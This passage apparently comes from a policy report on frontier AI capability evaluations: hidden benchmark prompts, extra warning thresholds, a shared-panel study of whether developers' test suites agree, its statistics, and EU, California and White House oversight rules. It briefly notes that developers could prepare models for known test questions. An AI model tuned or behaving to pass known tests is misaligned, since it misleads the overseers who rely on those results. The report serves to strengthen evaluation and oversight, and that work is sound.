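An outside body can also run the test itself. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, keeps some of the prompts in its safety benchmark hidden. This makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the exact questions. The benchmark measures whether chatbots resist harmful requests, so it can't replace a capability test, but evaluators could hide capability tasks too. Some developers' reports already cover outside testing. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*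 (2026) has sections on independent external testing for biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

### More levels, more borders

There is a good case for adding warning levels between the main thresholds for biological weapons, because even an honest developer will lean towards placing a model below a threshold. Developers can't test a whole attack, so to place a model above the threshold they need evidence that it comes close to helping someone complete one. To place it below, they only need to point to one step that remains doubtful.

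Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold but introduced protections against novel weapons anyway. The protections were probably sensible, but the verdict did not require them, and another company with the same evidence could have done less.

Intermediate levels could depend on things developers can measure, such as how quickly novices finish one step of the work with a model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model. If a developer committed to these triggers in advance, clear progress on a single step would be enough to require more protection, and the developer would have to justify not adding it.

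However, each new level adds another border where suites can disagree. AILuminate's five grades, from Poor to Excellent, already have four borders. If models' true scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each suite's standard error were 7 points, two suites with one border would disagree on about 8% of models. With four well-separated borders, they would disagree on about 32%.

But if the levels divide the same total safeguards into four equal steps, each disagreement is only a quarter as large, so the average difference in treatment is still 8% (32% × ¼). Companies would more often face slightly different requirements, but much less often face a choice between full safeguards and none. That seems preferable when a model's position is doubtful.

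Each added level still requires developers to find another set of matching cut scores, which they have struggled to do even for a single threshold. A level is worth adding only if developers can measure the step it depends on and crossing it requires them to do something specific.

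## Measuring agreement on a shared panel of models

Developers need to know how often their suites disagree before they can align their cut scores, but nobody has published that figure for any two developers' own suites. An auditor could measure it with a shared-panel study, which compares the verdicts of two or more suites on the same group of models.

### Running the study

A regulator or auditor could carry out the study in six steps:

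1. Write down the hazard, the attacker, each suite's cut score and the treatment of undecided models before testing starts.
2. Choose the models, so that no suite's owner can fill the panel with easy cases.
3. Have each owner run its suite on every model, with its usual tools, attempts and computing budget.
4. Collect each owner's verdicts before it learns anyone else's.
5. Count the matches and the splits in a two-by-two table.
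6. Investigate every split.

Anterola and colleagues cite METR's finding that only nine of twelve published safety policies contain capability thresholds.

The owners should keep their usual conditions because the study is meant to show how verdicts differ in practice. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that companies may run and score even the same benchmark inconsistently. Identical settings would hide that source of disagreement. But the model has to be identical, including which safeguards are switched off, because variants that shared the name GPT-6.2 Astra behaved in opposite ways.

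A developer may be better at getting the most out of its own models than out of a rival's. Its suite would then tend to put its own models above the threshold and rivals' models below. To limit this, each model's owner could give all the testers the same advice and software.

Code names won't hide a model's identity for long, because its style may reveal it. Blinding matters most for the experts who judge the results, and they can work from edited transcripts.

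When two suites put a model on different sides of the threshold, the auditor can rerun both on new tasks. If the disagreement disappears, chance is a likely explanation. If it persists, the auditor can rerun one suite with the other's tools and budget to see whether differences in elicitation are responsible. For disagreements that remain after both checks, their direction helps show whether the suites set their thresholds at different levels or measure different abilities.

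The auditor should also check some of the matches, in case both suites have missed the same danger. This is easier if the panel includes a few models that researchers have already tested in realistic trials with people. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such trials periodically, instead of for every release, and using them to calibrate cheaper tests.

### How many models it takes

If two suites disagree on a share *d* of models, the chance that *n* independent models produce no split is (1 − *d*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is therefore

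upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 30 models and no splits, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 models without a split, and more if there are any:

| Splits found | Models needed to show a rate below 10% | Models needed to show a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

This standard is demanding, because even two suites that disagree on only 2% of models would get through 59 models without a split just 30% of the time. The auditor should set in advance the panel size and the number of splits to allow. Otherwise, a disappointed sponsor could keep adding models until the result looked good.

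Exposing a bad mismatch takes far fewer models. If two suites disagree on 30% of models near the threshold, a sample of ten such models has a 97% chance of including at least one disagreement. A small pilot is therefore worth running even though it can't show that two suites agree well.

The bounds also depend on how many of the models are near the threshold. If only ten of the 30 are, agreement on all 30 is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 26% among models like those ten. The other 20 are easy cases, so agreement on them adds almost no information about that rate.

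Even two parallel versions of one suite often disagree about models near the threshold, so perfect agreement between different suites is the wrong target there. The auditor needs to know how often each suite would disagree with a fresh version of itself. Suppose this rate is 30% for both suites on 20 borderline models. If the suites are equally precise and have matching cutoffs, they should disagree with each other on about six of the models. Twelve or more disagreements would happen by chance only about one time in 200, so that result would be strong evidence of a real difference between the suites.

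### Why related models count for less

The calculations so far treat every model as independent, but successive versions of a model share much of their training. If one version is unusually good at coding and poor at biology, the next probably is too, and two suites that split on the first are likely to split on the second. Survey researchers handle a similar problem with a correction for clusters:

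effective number of models = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *k*)

Here *m* is the number of models in each family and *k* is the correlation between splits within a family. Sixty models in 12 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, count as only about 20 independent models. If the suites agree on all 60, the disagreement rate could be as high as about 14%. If the suites always agreed or disagreed on a whole family together, the panel would count as only 12 independent models and this upper bound would rise to 22%.

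Nobody has measured *k* for capability suites. An auditor should at least report the number of model families alongside the number of models, because a panel of 60 models from three companies may be much less informative than it looks.

### Finding models near the threshold

New releases alone would fill a panel too slowly. If five companies each released four frontier models a year, collecting 59 models would take about three years. Models could also come from three other sources, each with a drawback.

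Training checkpoints can be close in ability, but an early one may do badly on a test simply because it hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are exploring tests on nearby checkpoints combined with automatic checks for later changes, and that these techniques "are not yet reliable". That is a problem when using a checkpoint to infer which side of a threshold the final model falls on, but it matters less here because a checkpoint can be a panel member in its own right.

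Older releases are useful for thresholds that models crossed a year or two ago, but much less useful for CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical level, which few if any models have reached.

Testers can also lower a strong model's performance gradually by restricting its computing budget. But a tight budget may ruin a long simulated attack and hardly affect a multiple-choice test, so the two tests can put the restricted model on different sides of a threshold even if they would agree on the unrestricted one. The restriction also overrides the owners' usual conditions. Results from restricted models therefore belong in a separate table.

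Choosing models near the threshold requires some way of ordering them, which is part of what a common scale would provide, but a very crude ordering is enough. If the auditor mistakenly picks a model that is far from both thresholds, the suites will probably agree about it and the study will have wasted one test. If the auditor uses suite A's scores to pick borderline models, it should discard those scores and run A again, because some models will have looked borderline only by luck.

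Checkpoints from one training run can be ordered by when they were saved. Suppose a developer has saved 32 checkpoints, and suite A puts the first below the threshold and the last above it. An auditor can test a checkpoint in the middle, then one in the middle of whichever half contains the change, and keep halving the range this way. Five tests are enough to find where A's verdict changes, if ability rises throughout the run and there is no measurement error. In practice, the auditor would need to repeat the runs on the last few checkpoints tested.

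The auditor then does the same with suite B. If A's result flips at checkpoint 14 and B's at checkpoint 20, the suites give different results for the six checkpoints from 14 to 19. Repeating the search on several companies' training runs shows whether A always flips first, which would suggest that the two thresholds are set at different levels, or does so only for some companies' models. This method doesn't measure how much more capable checkpoint 20 is than checkpoint 14, so it is far from providing a common scale.

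### Secrets, access, cost and time

Developers keep their test tasks secret because a leaked task is no longer a fair test, and because some biological tasks are hazardous to publish. Each developer can run its own tests and send the auditor only the verdicts. But a company that tests a rival's model through the rival's servers still reveals its tasks to the rival. A government institute could avoid this by running both the tests and the models on its own secure computers, if the companies trusted it with them.

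Access to the models may be the harder problem. Testers need versions that seldom refuse requests, and a company has little reason to give those to a competitor. A public body could more plausibly host the tests. According to the consultancy EY, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached voluntary agreements in May 2026 for access to several leading developers' models before release. The center could test different companies' models side by side, but the companies can decline, as the UK institute has found.

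Running two suites on 60 models takes 120 complete evaluations. Automated tests would mostly require computing time, but trials with people are probably not feasible at this scale. If each model needed ten participants for two days, as in the larger groups of Anthropic's 2025 weapons-planning trial, one suite would take up to 1,200 person-days before anyone graded a plan. A realistic study would cover the automated tests first and use human trials only for a few of the splits, so it would not test a developer's whole verdict.

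The suites may change before the study ends. Developers replace tests that the best models have nearly mastered, and as elicitation improves, old results can underestimate what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating some results as valid for a limited time. The study should therefore freeze a copy of each suite and keep the panel's models available, so that when a developer revises its suite, only that suite has to be rerun. New models can replace the oldest ones a few at a time.

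### What developers could publish now

A developer does not have to wait for a study to show how firm its verdict is. For each suite with a cut score, it could publish the cut, the model's distance from it and the chance that a rerun on fresh tasks would change the verdict:

distance = (score − cut score) / standard error

chance of a changed verdict = Φ(−|distance| / √2)

The √2 is there because the first score and the rerun both contain error. Leaving it out treats the first score as the true score, which makes the verdict look too secure:

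| Distance from the cut, in standard errors | Chance of a changed verdict, first score treated as true | Chance of a changed verdict, error in both scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 36% |
| 1 | 16% | 24% |
| 2 | 2% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2% |

A model that scores 53% with a standard error of 7 points, against a cut of 60%, is one standard error below the cut. Its "below" verdict has about a 24% chance of changing. The formula assumes normal errors and no earlier knowledge of the model, but it doesn't need a group of comparable models, as the correction described earlier does.

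Readers should not use the distance to rank models from different companies. The same 7 points would be about two standard errors on a 200-task suite, so a longer suite makes a model look further from the threshold without making it safer. The developer should also state the number of tasks and attempts, the computing budget and the exact model version.

Publishing these figures would not reveal any test tasks. The larger difficulty is that many verdicts are not based on a cut score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, and notes that thresholds often use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A company that relies on expert judgement could instead publish how many of its reviewers would have put the model on the other side of the threshold, and what evidence would have changed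 the decision.

### Who could require any of this

As of December 2026, the EU code of practice, California's SB 53 and the White House accord do not require a shared-panel study. The EU code comes closest to requiring the information needed for such a study.

The safety chapter of the EU code applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. These companies may follow the code or show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and accessing or recalling models.

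*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Companies must add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, among other uncertainties. They must also report all relevant test results to the EU's AI Office, explain how they scored the tests and elicited the model, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For their most capable models, they generally have to update the report every six months, though the public may get only a summary.

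After a model's release, the code also requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and they can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. Models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed are exempt. A separate rule requires independent evaluators to take part in testing, with exemptions for similarly safe models and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, as the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

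An outside evaluator with this access could run a second test suite on several companies' models, though these provisions do not require it to use a competitor's suite. A company must update its report when new developments materially undermine the validity of its tests, and a series of unexplained disagreements between suites over which side of a threshold a model falls on might well qualify.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires less. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds and how they use third parties. When they release a frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They choose both the tests and the cut scores, and may redact trade secrets. Developers that break their own framework face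 penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the final law for lacking a robust requirement of this kind. Those audits would have checked whether a company followed its own protocols, not whether a rival's test suite would have given the same verdict. The law could still encourage such comparisons indirectly, because developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards. If a standards body recommended testing on shared panels of models or publishing error rates, developers would at least have to address the recommendation.

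The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six signatories agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The controls include monitoring models' capabilities and alignment. The outside auditor assesses whether those controls work. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) instead describes the auditor as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

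In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards due by 31 January 2027 are "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The published wording mentions neither common thresholds nor comparisons between companies' tests.

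The accord could still lead to a shared panel, because the signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. As a pilot, they could have their auditors exchange verdicts on a dozen older models. This would not require a new law, but the companies would have to consent, and they might not like the results.
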